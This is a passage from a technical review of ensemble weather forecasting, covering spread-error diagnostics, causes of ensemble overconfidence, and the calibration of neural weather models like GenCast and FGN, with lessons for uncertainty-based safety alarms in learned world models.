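These small figures understate the value of spread for a safety rule, because the scores average over all forecasts and most days have middling spread. A rule that stops an agent only at high spread relies on spread where it is most informative. In the middling cases, a penalty like MOPO's would lower rewards according to differences in spread that are poor predictors of the next error.

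### Comparing averages within bins

If spread is the width of a distribution, it should be compared with the width of the errors that follow a given spread. Estimating that width requires pooling many forecasts with similar spreads, because a single forecast gives only one error. Grimit and Mass therefore replaced the correlation with bins, an approach they developed further in 2007. Leutbecher's version sorts the forecasts by spread into 20 equal groups and computes the root-mean-square spread and error in each. In a perfect ensemble, the two match in every group after correcting for ensemble size. *Probabilistic mesoscale forecast error prediction using short-range ensembles* (Grimit, 2004) defines a perfect relationship as this match.

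The same data can look very different under the two tests. Roulston (2005), in *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts*, studied forecasts for North America from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For air pressure patterns about 5 km up, four days ahead, spread had a correlation of 0.43 with the absolute error of the ensemble's unperturbed forecast. But when Roulston sorted the forecasts by spread and averaged the errors in blocks of 1,000, the averages plotted against spread lay close to a straight line. A perfect ensemble has a slope of about 0.80 in such a plot, because the average absolute error of a normal distribution is 0.80 times its standard deviation. Someone expecting a slope of 1 would wrongly conclude that the perfect ensemble's spread was too large.

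In *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014), Hopson also objected that the correlation mixes the quality of the ensemble with the stability of the system being predicted. He proposed asking separately whether the spread varies enough to be worth computing, which $g$ measures, and whether the expected error varies with it. Comparing the correlation with its limit helps answer the second question. In *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, Hopson, Weiss and Webster estimated the limit by picking a member at random and treating it as the truth. For ECMWF rainfall forecasts in the Brahmaputra basin, at four lead times from one to ten days, the actual correlations were between 0.33 and 0.41 and the limits between 0.49 and 0.68. Although the four correlations were similar, the lowest occurred at the lead time with the highest limit and reached only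 half of it, while the others reached nearly three quarters of theirs.

Making an ensemble's spread more reliable can make it less informative. Hopson found that statistical correction could make the spread of real forecasts as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but it removed some of the information that variation in the spread could carry. In the extreme case, a correction that gives every forecast the same, correct average spread is reliable but can't warn which forecasts are likely to have larger errors.

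Binned tests have a weakness of their own in small ensembles. The group with the highest measured spread contains many forecasts whose members happened to fall far apart, and the group with the lowest contains many whose members happened to fall close together. The errors therefore differ less between groups than the spreads do. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) demonstrates this with ECMWF forecasts several weeks ahead by treating members as the truth, which removes every real fault, and still finds slopes that depart from 1. For normal draws, the slope of squared error against $s^2$, after the correction by $1+1/M$, is

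$$\frac{1-h}{1-h+\frac{2}{M-1}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad h=e^{-4b^2}$$

At $b=0.5$ this gives 0.94 for fifty members but 0.56 for five. A tester who didn't account for ensemble size would conclude that five perfect world models exaggerate the differences between safe and risky predictions. Chance also makes the spread look more variable than it is. If the true spread never changed, the measured spread of five members would still vary with an apparent $b$ of 0.40, as much as in a typical weather ensemble.

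A good binned result also needs comparison with a predictor that takes less computation. For temperature near the ground, four days ahead, spread explained 14.7% of the variation in Roulston's errors. The average error at the same place over the past month explained 13.1%, which suggests that much of spread's apparent success came from some places always being harder to forecast. Within each place, the figures were 10.8% and 6.2%, which is better evidence that spread tracks changes from day to day. For rainfall one day ahead, Hopson and colleagues found that a simple statistical rule, which predicts larger errors for heavier forecast rain, did slightly better than the ensemble's spread. A robot's equivalent might be a rule that predicts larger errors at higher speed, and an ensemble that does no better than such a rule isn't worth its computing time as an alarm.

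### What follows for an agent

Suppose a robot has a perfect ensemble with many members, whose errors follow normal distributions. The ensemble's spread is 0.1 m in nine in ten situations and 0.3 m in the rest. An error above 0.4 m counts as large.

| | Spread 0.1 m | Spread 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected number of large errors | 0.6 | 182 |

The correlation between spread and error is only 0.51, yet an alarm that sounds whenever spread exceeds 0.2 m would catch 99.7% of the large errors. It would also sound 818 times when no large error followed. A better estimate of spread could not prevent these false alarms, because the ensemble already gives the right distribution every time. A low correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that an ensemble is bad, or that it would make a bad alarm.

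The correlation also depends on which situations are tested. If the robot's makers tested it only in the 9,000 ordinary situations, the spread would be the same in all of them and would explain none of the variation in error. Adding the unfamiliar situations would raise the correlation to 0.51, even though the ensemble is the same. Correlations from two robots, or from one robot on two sets of tasks, are therefore hard to compare unless each is reported with its limit. Hopson's method of treating one member as the truth can estimate this limit.

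A high correlation also doesn't show that spread has the right scale. If every spread in the example were halved, to 0.05 m and 0.15 m, the correlation would stay at 0.51, but no spread would reach the alarm limit of 0.2 m, and all 182 or so large errors would pass without warning. Lowering the limit to 0.1 m would fix this, but the correlation can't be used to detect the problem. A binned comparison can, because the errors in both groups would be twice what the spread implies. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), a study of models that simulate atoms, uses both kinds of test for this reason. It checks the ranking with a rank correlation, which ignores scale, and checks the scale by comparing predicted variance with squared error in 15 bins.

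The example assumes the robot has access to the ensemble's true spread. With only five members, the measured spread would fall below the 0.2 m limit in about 22% of the situations where the true spread is 0.3 m. More than a fifth of the large errors would then come without an alarm, even though the ensemble's only flaw is its small size.

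## Why have weather ensembles been overconfident, and what reduced it?

Weather ensembles have usually had less spread than error, which forecasters call underdispersion. Their members differed in some sources of forecast error but shared the rest, and an error that every member makes doesn't show up as disagreement. Weather services have spent three decades looking for the missing sources of error and representing them in their ensembles. By 2025, ECMWF's ensemble had about the right spread for some quantities, too little for others and too much for a few.

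### Building the members

ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) both began running ensembles operationally in December 1992, and the Canadian weather service followed in 1998. Buizza, Houtekamer and colleagues, in *Assessment of the status of global ensemble prediction*, compare the three systems as they stood in the summer of 2002. They write the forecast of member $j$ for time $T$ as

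$$e_j(T)=e_j(0)+\int_0^T\big[A_j(e_j,t)+P_j(e_j,t)\big]\,dt$$

Here $e_j(0)$ is the member's starting state. $A_j$ is the rate of change from processes the model computes directly, such as pressure forces. $P_j$ is the rate of change from processes it can only approximate with simplified formulas, such as turbulence and cloud formation. Members can therefore differ in their starting states, in how they compute the weather from there, or in both.

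A forecast starts from the analysis, a best estimate of the current atmosphere. Data assimilation produces this estimate by combining new observations with a recent forecast. The three services represented errors in the analysis differently.

NCEP used bred vectors. It ran the model from two slightly different states, took the difference between the two forecasts, shrank it to the size of a typical analysis error and added it to the next analysis. After many rounds, the remaining differences are mostly those that grow fastest in the current weather. ECMWF used singular vectors, the small changes to the analysis calculated to grow most over a set period, such as 48 hours. Canada added random errors to the observations and ran a separate assimilation for each altered set.

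| Service, 2002 | Perturbed members | Starting states | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 50 | Singular vectors | One model, with random changes to its physics |
| Canada | 16 | Assimilations of altered observations | Two models, with several versions of their physics |
| NCEP | 10 | Bred vectors | One model, unperturbed |

ECMWF has since added an ensemble of data assimilations, similar in spirit to Canada's method, and still uses singular vectors alongside it.

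Members of a learned world model ensemble usually start a rollout from the same state and differ in their weights, whereas NCEP's members started from different states and shared one model. The learned ensembles therefore include error in the model but usually leave out error in the starting state, while NCEP's did the reverse.

### Counting the outcomes that members miss

A rank histogram shows how often the outcome falls below, between and above an ensemble's members. Suppose three members forecast temperatures of 11, 13 and 16 °C. These values divide the scale into four slots: below 11, 11 to 13, 13 to 16, and above 16. If the temperature turns out to be 17 °C, the forecaster adds one to the top slot. For a perfect ensemble, every slot is equally likely, so after many days each holds about 25% of the outcomes. Now suppose the members are centred correctly but have half the spread they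 should. With normal distributions, the shares become about 35%, 15%, 15% and 35%, a U shape that is the usual sign of underdispersion.

Buizza and colleagues similarly measured how much more often outcomes fell outside the whole ensemble than chance would produce. They cut all three ensembles to ten perturbed members and tested forecasts of pressure patterns about 5 km up, over the northern mid-latitudes, from May to July 2002. In every system, error grew faster than spread. According to Leutbecher's summary, all three had too much spread at first and too little later. ECMWF's spread came closest to matching its error overall, and its shortfall near day ten was fairly moderate after allowing for the small number of members.

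One day ahead, ECMWF's ensemble also had too little spread in some regions and too much in others. These errors cancelled in the average, so the average spread looked adequate even though too many outcomes fell outside the range of the ensemble's members. A robot's ensemble could have the same problem if its spread were too small near walls and too large on open floors.

A regional ensemble in China had a much larger gap between error and spread. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity of Ensemble Forecast Verification to Model Bias*, tested its 15 members over July 2016. In three-day forecasts of temperature about 5 km up, the error was 1.8 °C and the spread was 0.95 °C. In a perfect ensemble of that size, error would exceed spread by only about 3%.

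The US ensemble forecast that started on 11 September 2014 gave high confidence that Hurricane Odile would stay offshore, but the storm struck Mexico's Baja California peninsula. NOAA (2015) compared the forecast with the observed track and used the case to argue for representing forecast uncertainty better. It takes a long record, not one miss, to show that an ensemble is underdispersed, because even a perfect ensemble sometimes misses. For any given quantity, the values from its $M$ members mark out $M+1$ slots, two of them outside the ensemble's range, and the outcome is equally likely to fall in each. With 20 members, the outcome falls outside the range in 2 of 21 cases on average, or about 10%.

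### Errors in the starting state

Ten perturbations can sample only a few of the many ways an analysis may be wrong. Buizza and colleagues calculated how much of the 12- to 24-hour forecast error the best combination of an ensemble's perturbations could reproduce. For the US ensemble, it was about 38% of the error variance over North America and 53% over Europe, compared with about 25% and 40% for the other two ensembles.

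A simple remedy is to make the perturbations larger. NCEP set them somewhat above the estimated error of the analysis, and Canada multiplied its random observation errors by 1.8. Both did this to compensate for model errors that their ensembles didn't represent well. Larger perturbations create too much spread at the start, and at NCEP they made forecasts slightly worse in the first days but better later.

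ECMWF later made the spread grow faster instead, through changes to its model's physics that made the simulated weather more active. Leutbecher reports that ECMWF could then reduce its starting perturbations by 30% and still have the right spread several days ahead. This removed the early excess of spread and brought spread and error much closer together outside the tropics. In the tropics, the ensemble still generally had too little spread in 2009.

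Feng, Toth and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Forecasting*, object to perturbed starting states altogether. The atmosphere's state has a great many dimensions, and in such a space a random perturbation $p$ is almost perpendicular to the actual error $e$ of the analysis. If the two have the same length, then

$$|e+p|^2 = |e|^2+|p|^2+2\,e\cdot p \approx 2|e|^2$$

and a typical member starts about 41% further from the truth than the unperturbed analysis. In their tests, members did worse than the unperturbed forecast until the medium range, and products made from the ensemble lost 18 hours' worth of forecast information. They ask whether statistics of past errors could provide equally good probabilities at a fraction of the cost.

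Earlier comparisons had favoured ensembles. In 2003, for example, Roulston and Smith found that probabilities from an ensemble scored much better than probabilities built around a single higher-resolution forecast at three to ten days ahead. The objection is also weaker against alarms than against forecasts, because an alarm requires an estimate of the error's likely size but not its direction. Feng and colleagues accept that outcomes for single quantities, such as the pressure pattern at one place, usually fall within the ensemble's range.

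### Errors in the model

Perturbing the initial conditions doesn't help if every member makes the same mistake in computing the weather. In 2002, NCEP's ensemble was the only one of the three that didn't also perturb its model, and after the first day its spread grew the slowest. Buizza and colleagues think the lack of model perturbations was the most likely reason.

ECMWF had introduced stochastic physics in October 1998. The scheme multiplies the approximated part of the calculation by a random factor:

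$$P_j \;\longrightarrow\; (1+r_j)\,P_j$$

Each random number $r_j$ applies throughout a 10-degree box for six hours, because independent changes at every point and time step would largely cancel out. A 1999 evaluation found that the scheme increased spread by only about 6% at day seven, and in 2002 error still grew faster than spread.

The scheme also made heavy rain more common in the model. According to Leutbecher, rainfall above 30 mm in six hours became about three times as frequent in the tropics as in the unperturbed model, and about 1.5 times as frequent elsewhere. The scheme still improved the probability forecasts. A later revision generated more spread with much less extra heavy rain, so the two effects were at least partly separable. Anyone who adds random changes to a world model to increase its spread should check that the rollouts remain realistic.

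Another remedy is to use more than one model. Canada added a second model to its ensemble in 1999 and noted better rank histograms and a better correlation between spread and skill. In the 2002 comparison, its ensemble had the fewest excess outliers, even though its average spread grew too slowly. Its models had different persistent errors, which probably helped some member land beyond the outcome. But several models can still share a fault. Wang and colleagues cite two multi-model ensembles, one North American and one Spanish, that other researchers found underdispersed.

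Ensembles also have too little spread because a model can't represent motions smaller than its grid, so the energy in these motions can't feed back into larger weather systems as it does in the real atmosphere. NOAA describes a remedy called stochastic energy backscatter, which estimates the energy lost at each time step and injects it into the scales the model represents. A finer grid also reduces the problem, because the model can then represent more of the small motions directly. Leutbecher names higher resolution and the revised physics as the two main steps that improved ECMWF's match between spread and error after 2002.

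### Errors that statistics can remove

Much of the Chinese ensemble's apparent overconfidence came from a bias its members shared. All were too warm, in some places by a monthly average of more than 2.5 °C. The ensemble already used several versions of its physics, so varying the model had not removed the problem.

Wang and colleagues estimated the bias $B$ at each place and lead time with a running average of past errors:

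$$B(t) = (1-w)\,B(t-1) + w\,\big[f(t)-a(t)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, $a$ is the analysis later used as the truth, and $w$ is 0.02, so the average reaches back roughly 50 days. Subtracting $B$ from each member left the spread almost unchanged but greatly reduced the error. The ratio of error to spread fell from 1.4–1.9, depending on lead time, to 1.0–1.3.

That change is far larger than the 6% from stochastic physics, though the two figures come from different ensembles and use different measures. It improved the scale of the warning much more than its ranking of places by error. Three days ahead, the correlation between spread and error across the map rose only from 0.31 to 0.35.

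Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce the model's bias instead of increasing spread to cover it, and that bias shouldn't count against the ensemble method. This makes sense for designing perturbations, but anyone who acts on the forecasts faces the total error, including bias, and the spread understates that error until the bias is removed.

Other methods correct the spread as well. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which Gneiting and colleagues introduced in 2005, replaces the members with a single normal distribution. In its simplest form this is

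$$y \sim \mathcal{N}\big(a+b\,\bar\mu,\;\; c+d\,s^2\big)$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the ensemble mean and $s$ the spread. The forecaster fits the four numbers to past forecasts and outcomes. $a$ and $b$ correct the mean, $c$ adds variance that the ensemble always lacks, and $d$ determines how far the forecast's uncertainty follows the spread. If $d$ comes out near zero, the spread says little about which forecasts are less certain than usual. Bayesian model averaging instead places a distribution around each corrected member and averages these distributions, with weights based on how well each member has done. Both methods need past cases that resemble the current one, so they can't correct for an error that has not yet appeared in the record.

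### Where ECMWF's ensemble stands now

In November 2024, ECMWF replaced its stochastic scheme, which randomly scaled the combined result of the model's approximate formulas, with one that perturbs the formulas themselves. Unlike the old scheme, the new one conserves moisture and energy locally. The same upgrade gave the ensemble of data assimilations a finer grid.

Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for wind near the ground in the northern winter improved by 12% one day ahead and by 6% ten days ahead. The CRPS measures the distance between a forecast distribution and the outcome. The main reasons for the improvement included greater spread and changes to the model's wind calculation and land surface, so the figures don't isolate the gain from the new scheme.

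How well the ensemble spread matches the forecast error now depends on what is being forecast. In the northern winter of 2024–25, the two matched very well for pressure patterns about 5 km up. For temperature about 1.5 km up, the spread was even further below the error than in earlier years. For tropical cyclone positions, the spread had been slightly too small for a few years but was slightly too large in the latest season.

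How well spread predicts error also depends on lead time. When Haiden and colleagues grouped forecasts by spread, the errors followed the spread only moderately well one day ahead, but much better six days ahead.

For surface winds, the correction turned a spread that was too small into one that was too large, which led some individual members to produce rather extreme scenarios. ECMWF reports in its account of the upgrade that the next version of the model, Cycle 50r1, addresses this excess spread. Cycle 50r1 entered service in May 2026, according to ECMWF's *Section 2A.1.2.1 Medium Range Ensemble forecasts*.

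### When the diagnosis is wrong

These improvements relied on diagnostics that can mislead. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that an unreliable ensemble can still produce a flat rank histogram. His counterexample mixes forecasts that are biased high, forecasts that are biased low, and forecasts with too much spread. The table works through a similar case with three ensemble members and normal distributions. Each kind of forecast is equally common, and the biases are half the outcome's standard deviation.

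| Kind of day | Below all members | Lower middle slot | Upper middle slot | Above all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts too low | 14% | 20% | 27% | 39% |
| Forecasts too high | 39% | 27% | 20% | 14% |
| Spread 30% too large | 22% | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| All days together | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The combined histogram looks perfect, although the ensemble is wrong every day. On the first kind of day, the outcome exceeds every member 39% of the time instead of the expected 25%. If the quantity were a robot's stopping distance, those would be the dangerous days. Separate histograms for different conditions would reveal the fault if the tester knew which conditions to separate.

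Dirkson and Buehner argue that "underdispersion" is ill-defined, because an ensemble can have less spread than error and still need its spread reduced. In their main example, real weather varies around its long-run average with a standard deviation of 1, but each of the ensemble's 50 members varies with a standard deviation of 2. Each member has a correlation of 0.9 with the truth and with every other member. Their formulas give the figures below for the original ensemble and two attempts to correct it.

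| Ensemble | Spread | Error | Correlation of a member with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| With random noise added to each member | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| With each member's departure from average halved | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

The original ensemble has less spread than error and a U-shaped histogram because its members exaggerate every departure from average. Halving these departures cuts the error by two thirds and makes the ensemble fully reliable, with half the original spread. Widening the ensemble by adding noise also makes spread and error agree and flattens the histogram, but it makes each member a worse forecast.

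A better overall score after widening an ensemble doesn't prove that too little spread was the problem. Adding the noise is the wrong choice here, but for normal distributions it still improves the CRPS by about 4%, while halving the departures improves it by about 70%. EMOS would handle this case correctly, because fitting $b$ to past outcomes would give a value close to 0.5.

Errors can cancel in operational forecasts too. Dirkson and Buehner examined two summer months of forecasts from Canada's 20-member ensemble, looking at temperatures less than 1 km up, predicted five days ahead. Across part of the southeastern United States, the ensemble's spread matched its error after they removed the average bias, and the rank histogram was roughly flat. But the members varied too much over time, and the ensemble predicted extreme heat too often.

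The argument limits what one can conclude from a gap between spread and error, but it doesn't make the older measurements wrong. If members vary over time as much as reality does and have no average bias, a spread smaller than the error does mean the ensemble needs more spread. Dirkson and Buehner therefore propose testing the three conditions for exchangeability separately, at each place and lead time, so that violations can't cancel out. The Chinese ensemble supports their advice, since widening it to match the error would have left its warm bias in place. A developer who tunes an ensemble of world models until spread equals error could likewise leave a bias uncorrected.

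### When the members are noisier than the weather

Some long-range ensembles are underconfident instead. Their mean predicts the real weather better than it predicts their own members, which forecasters call the signal-to-noise paradox. They measure it by dividing the mean's correlation with outcomes by its correlation with individual members. A perfect ensemble has a ratio of 1, while correlations of 0.45 and 0.30, for example, give a ratio of 1.5.

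Roberts and Vitart (2025), in *Ensemble Reliability and the Signal-to-Noise Paradox in ECMWF Subseasonal Forecasts*, studied the winter North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that influences European weather. They found a ratio of about 1.5 in forecasts from 2001 to 2020, averaged over days 16 to 45. The ratio for daily values was about 1 in a set of 3,120 forecasts from 1959 to 2023, which had fewer members and a coarser grid. There is no consensus on the cause, and Roberts and Vitart show that small samples can produce some of the strange values by chance. Where the effect is real, the predictable signal in each member is too weak compared with its noise, so an agent that distrusts forecasts when members disagree would reject forecasts that deserve more confidence.

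## Do learned weather models know when they will be wrong?

A neural weather model is a world model without actions. It predicts the state of the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead, and forecasts further by running repeatedly on its own predictions. Most of these models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from old observations and a physical model. Forecasters can compare predictions with the real weather every day, so weather models provide the best available evidence on whether the spread among a learned model's forecasts can match their error. The best of these models now have about the right spread on ordinary days but too little in tropical cyclones. Nobody seems to have published the measurement that a safety rule would need for events unlike anything in the training data.

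### Why retrained networks agreed too closely

Scher and Messori (2021) turned a neural weather model into an ensemble in four ways: retraining the network, switching off random parts of it, perturbing the starting state at random, and perturbing it with singular vectors. Retraining improved the ensemble mean most, but an ensemble with a better mean can still have too little spread. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) lists this work among several early ensembles of neural weather models, which tended to have too little spread.

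Much of the shortfall arises because these networks were trained to minimise squared error. When several outcomes are possible, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is their average, so every network learns roughly the same average whatever its random start, as in the wet floor example. The average of many possible storms is a smooth blur, so the networks' forecasts also lose fine detail further ahead.

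Perturbing the starting state adds another source of disagreement. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) combines this with retraining. Its ensemble has 29 networks, each trained from scratch, and adds each bred vector to the analysis to start one member and subtracts it to start another. The vectors are set to 0.35 times the network's typical error two days ahead. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) report that this ensemble performed comparably to operational systems on tests of physical realism. They then gave every network 128 vectors, producing 7,424 members for each day of summer 2023.

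The outcome would fall outside the range of a perfect 58-member ensemble about 3.4% of the time, and outside that of a perfect 7,424-member ensemble about 0.03% of the time. The larger ensemble can therefore estimate the probability of events that the smaller one would usually miss. But all of its members come from 29 networks trained on the same data, and adding more starting states does not remove errors that the networks share.

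### Training a network to produce spread

Later models learn to generate a range of outcomes. GenCast, a diffusion model, starts with random noise and uses the two most recent weather states to refine it in stages into a plausible next state. Different noise produces a different ensemble member, so one network can generate an ensemble of any size.

The other approach changes the score that the network minimises in training. It uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for a forecast distribution $F$ and an outcome $y$ is

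$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]$ is 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble with members $x_1,\dots,x_M$, the integral equals

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y|\;-\;\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|$$

The first term is the members' average distance from the outcome, and the second lowers the score more the farther the members are from one another. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when the forecast distribution is the true one. With a single member, the CRPS is the absolute error.

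Training on large ensembles is expensive, so developers use between two and four members. At that size the formula gives too little credit for spread. The "fair" version corrects this by replacing $M^2$ with $M(M-1)$, and for two members it becomes

$$\tfrac12|x_1-y|+\tfrac12|x_2-y|-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|$$

Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 20 or 30 °C. If both members predict 25 °C, the score is 5 either way. If each member is an independent draw from the true distribution, the score averages 2.5. Training on this score therefore spreads the members by the right amount, whereas training on squared error would make both predict 25 °C.

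The fair score also has a flaw. It is zero whenever one of the two members matches the outcome exactly, no matter how far off the other is. Lang and colleagues avoid this with an "almost fair" score, a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS. Their model, a version of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), creates ensemble members by feeding new random noise into the network at every six-hour step.

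In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's FGN, which combines four independently trained networks with injected noise. At each step, 32 random numbers alter the calculation throughout a network, so the whole global forecast shifts coherently. Each ensemble member uses one network for the entire rollout, as in one version of PETS, and in the tests each network produced 14 of the 56 members. Alet and colleagues treat the injected noise as aleatoric uncertainty and the differences between networks as epistemic uncertainty.

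This makes FGN the weather model most similar to the ensembles that agents use, but the disagreement between its networks may contribute little to its success. A smaller version with only one network still beat GenCast on almost every measure, so most of the skill probably comes from the learned noise. One training run also produced a network whose rollouts sometimes became unstable, and the team had to find it and train a replacement. In an agent's ensemble, such a faulty network would cause disagreement unrelated to the agent's surroundings.

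### Spread and error on ordinary days

In tests on forecasts for 2023, the ratio of FGN's spread to its error stayed close to 1 up to 15 days ahead. GenCast's ratio was slightly further from 1 for the first five to seven days. FGN also had a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than GenCast on 99.9% of the combinations of quantity, height and lead time, by an average of 6.5%.

Unlike the early ensembles, which had too little spread, AIFS had more spread than error outside the tropics for a range of quantities, most visibly for pressure patterns about 5 km up. Lang and colleagues think the likely reason is that they took the starting states from ECMWF's physical ensemble, whose singular vectors add spread that the physical model needs. AIFS's errors are often 5–20% smaller, so it probably doesn't need this extra spread. In their first tests with different perturbations, spread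 and error agreed better. ECMWF has run the AIFS ensemble operationally since 2025. Developers who replace any world model with a more accurate one may have the same problem, because perturbations tuned to the old model's errors will be too large for the new one.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) compares operational systems' forecasts of near-surface temperature over land in 2022. The physical ensemble's ratio of spread to error was 0.65–0.7 at short lead times and rose to about 0.88 at five days. FGN and GenCast were well calibrated. At three days, FGN's CRPS was 25% better than the physical ensemble's, and GenCast's was 17% better.

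In the binned comparison, FGN's spread matched its error whether the spread was small or large. GenCast's did too, except that its large spreads were slightly too small. This flaw matters for an alarm based on spread, because large spreads would trigger it.

Wessel and colleagues also applied the statistical correction EMOS to the physical ensemble. This brought its ratio even closer to 1 than those of the neural models and improved its CRPS by 14%. So an ensemble's average spread can be well calibrated without a network trained to produce it, but the correction needs a long record of forecasts and outcomes, which here covered two years at every point on the map.

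### Record heat

An agent most needs a warning in situations its data barely cover, and record-breaking weather is a natural test of this. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that neural models underestimated both how often records are broken and how extreme they are. ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast did better, particularly on heat.

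Wessel and colleagues object that the comparison was mostly between different kinds of forecast. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 30 or 40 °C, and the record is 38 °C. A network trained on squared error predicts the average, 35 °C, so it never forecasts a record. A single physical run predicts 30 or 40 °C at random, so it has a larger mean squared error but forecasts records as often as they occur. Looking only at record days also favours forecasts that run high. On those days, ECMWF's single run was above its own ensemble's mean in more than 80% of cases.

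Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids the problem, and it reversed the result. Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest value from 1979 to 2017 for that place, month and hour. The first column of figures gives the range across lead times up to five days. The second is for three days ahead, where a value above 1 means that records occurred more often than the ensemble predicted.

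| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed, divided by records forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physical ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| The same, corrected with EMOS | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| FGN | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

EMOS had the best average ratio of spread to error, yet it predicted far too many records. So calibration over all days doesn't guarantee calibration for extremes.

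Even a perfect ensemble would miss many records, because selecting record days selects days when the outcome was unusually high. The shares in the first column, which are high even for the neural models, are therefore less alarming than they look. Suppose a perfect ensemble has 50 members and normally distributed forecasts. Over all days, about 2% of outcomes lie above every member. Among outcomes that break the record, that share rises to 12% if the record is one standard deviation above the centre of the forecast, and to 60% if it is two standard deviations above. The second column is the fairer test, because it doesn't select days by their outcome.

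These results also depend on which data the forecasts are scored against. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The operational neural models were trained on ERA5 and then on the operational analysis. When Wessel and colleagues scored them against ERA5, the models lost most of their advantage over the physical ensemble, which did better on some measures. The neural models did better again when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every member of their ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a thermometer measures one spot and the model predicts for a grid cell roughly 25 km across. Still, a world model's ensemble can have the right spread for its training data but too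 little for conditions at a particular place.

None of these figures shows whether spread rose before the records that the ensembles missed. In the physical ensemble, it fell before the heat in London on 19 July 2022. The forecasts converged below the temperature eventually observed, and at 36 and 12 hours ahead every member was too cool. A warning based on spread would have weakened as the event approached. The neural models, GenCast in particular, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. But this is one event in one city, and the paper's main results don't compare the spread before missed records with the spread before other days. Such a comparison would have to define a miss by the size of the error, because in a perfect ensemble the outcome falls outside the members' range equally often whether the spread is large or small.

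### Cyclones stronger than any in training

A local record isn't necessarily new to the model. A temperature that is unprecedented in London in July may be common in Madrid, so a network could have learned the relevant physics elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed all tropical cyclones of category 3 or above from the training data of FourCastNet, a neural weather model, retrained it, and tested it on storms of category 5, the strongest class.

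The retrained model forecast global weather about as accurately as a version trained on all the data, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast the category 5 storms accurately. Other versions, trained without the strong storms of a single ocean basin, could still forecast strong storms there with some skill, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This may be why the heat records were easier to forecast.

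The unchanged global accuracy is troubling for an agent because an ordinary test would not have revealed the gap. To design a safety rule based on disagreement, we would need to know whether several networks, all trained without strong storms, disagree more when one approaches. They might, because the inputs are unfamiliar, or they might all predict the same moderate storm. Nobody seems to have published this measurement for withheld cyclones or missed heat records, although the necessary networks and data exist.

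Tests of operational ensembles give a partial answer for strong storms in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested FGN and GenCast on cyclones from 2025. FGN gave the storm's true position a higher probability density than ECMWF's physical ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored. At intermediate lead times, both neural models forecast winds that were too weak and had too little spread, as shown by U-shaped rank histograms with the larger excess at the top. The physical ensemble had too much spread at short and intermediate lead times.

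FGN's ratio of spread to error is near 1 globally, but its forecasts of cyclone winds are overconfident. Both can be true because cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the map in global simulations, too little to affect an average. Using four separately trained networks did not prevent the overconfidence.

### Tiny errors that fail to grow

Perturbing a model's starting state gives a useful spread of forecasts only if the model amplifies errors about as fast as the real atmosphere does. In physical models, very small errors grow much faster than large ones. They grow first in storm clouds and then spread to larger weather systems. This process, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect, limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the observations.

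*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found no butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather, one of the first neural models to rival physical ones. Tiny starting errors grew far too slowly, which would wrongly imply that better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely. When the starting errors were as large as those forecasters face today, the model mostly agreed with physical simulations.

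Their follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested six neural models with starting errors 0.1% as large as today's. In a detailed physical model, the variance of the winds across five ensemble members grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and a much larger model, Aurora, showed no such rapid growth. Several others showed some, but it came from numerical noise, probably caused by rounding on graphics processors. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, a model that is part physics and part neural network, this growth disappeared completely when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors. Anyone who measures very small disagreements between world models should check for the same artefact.

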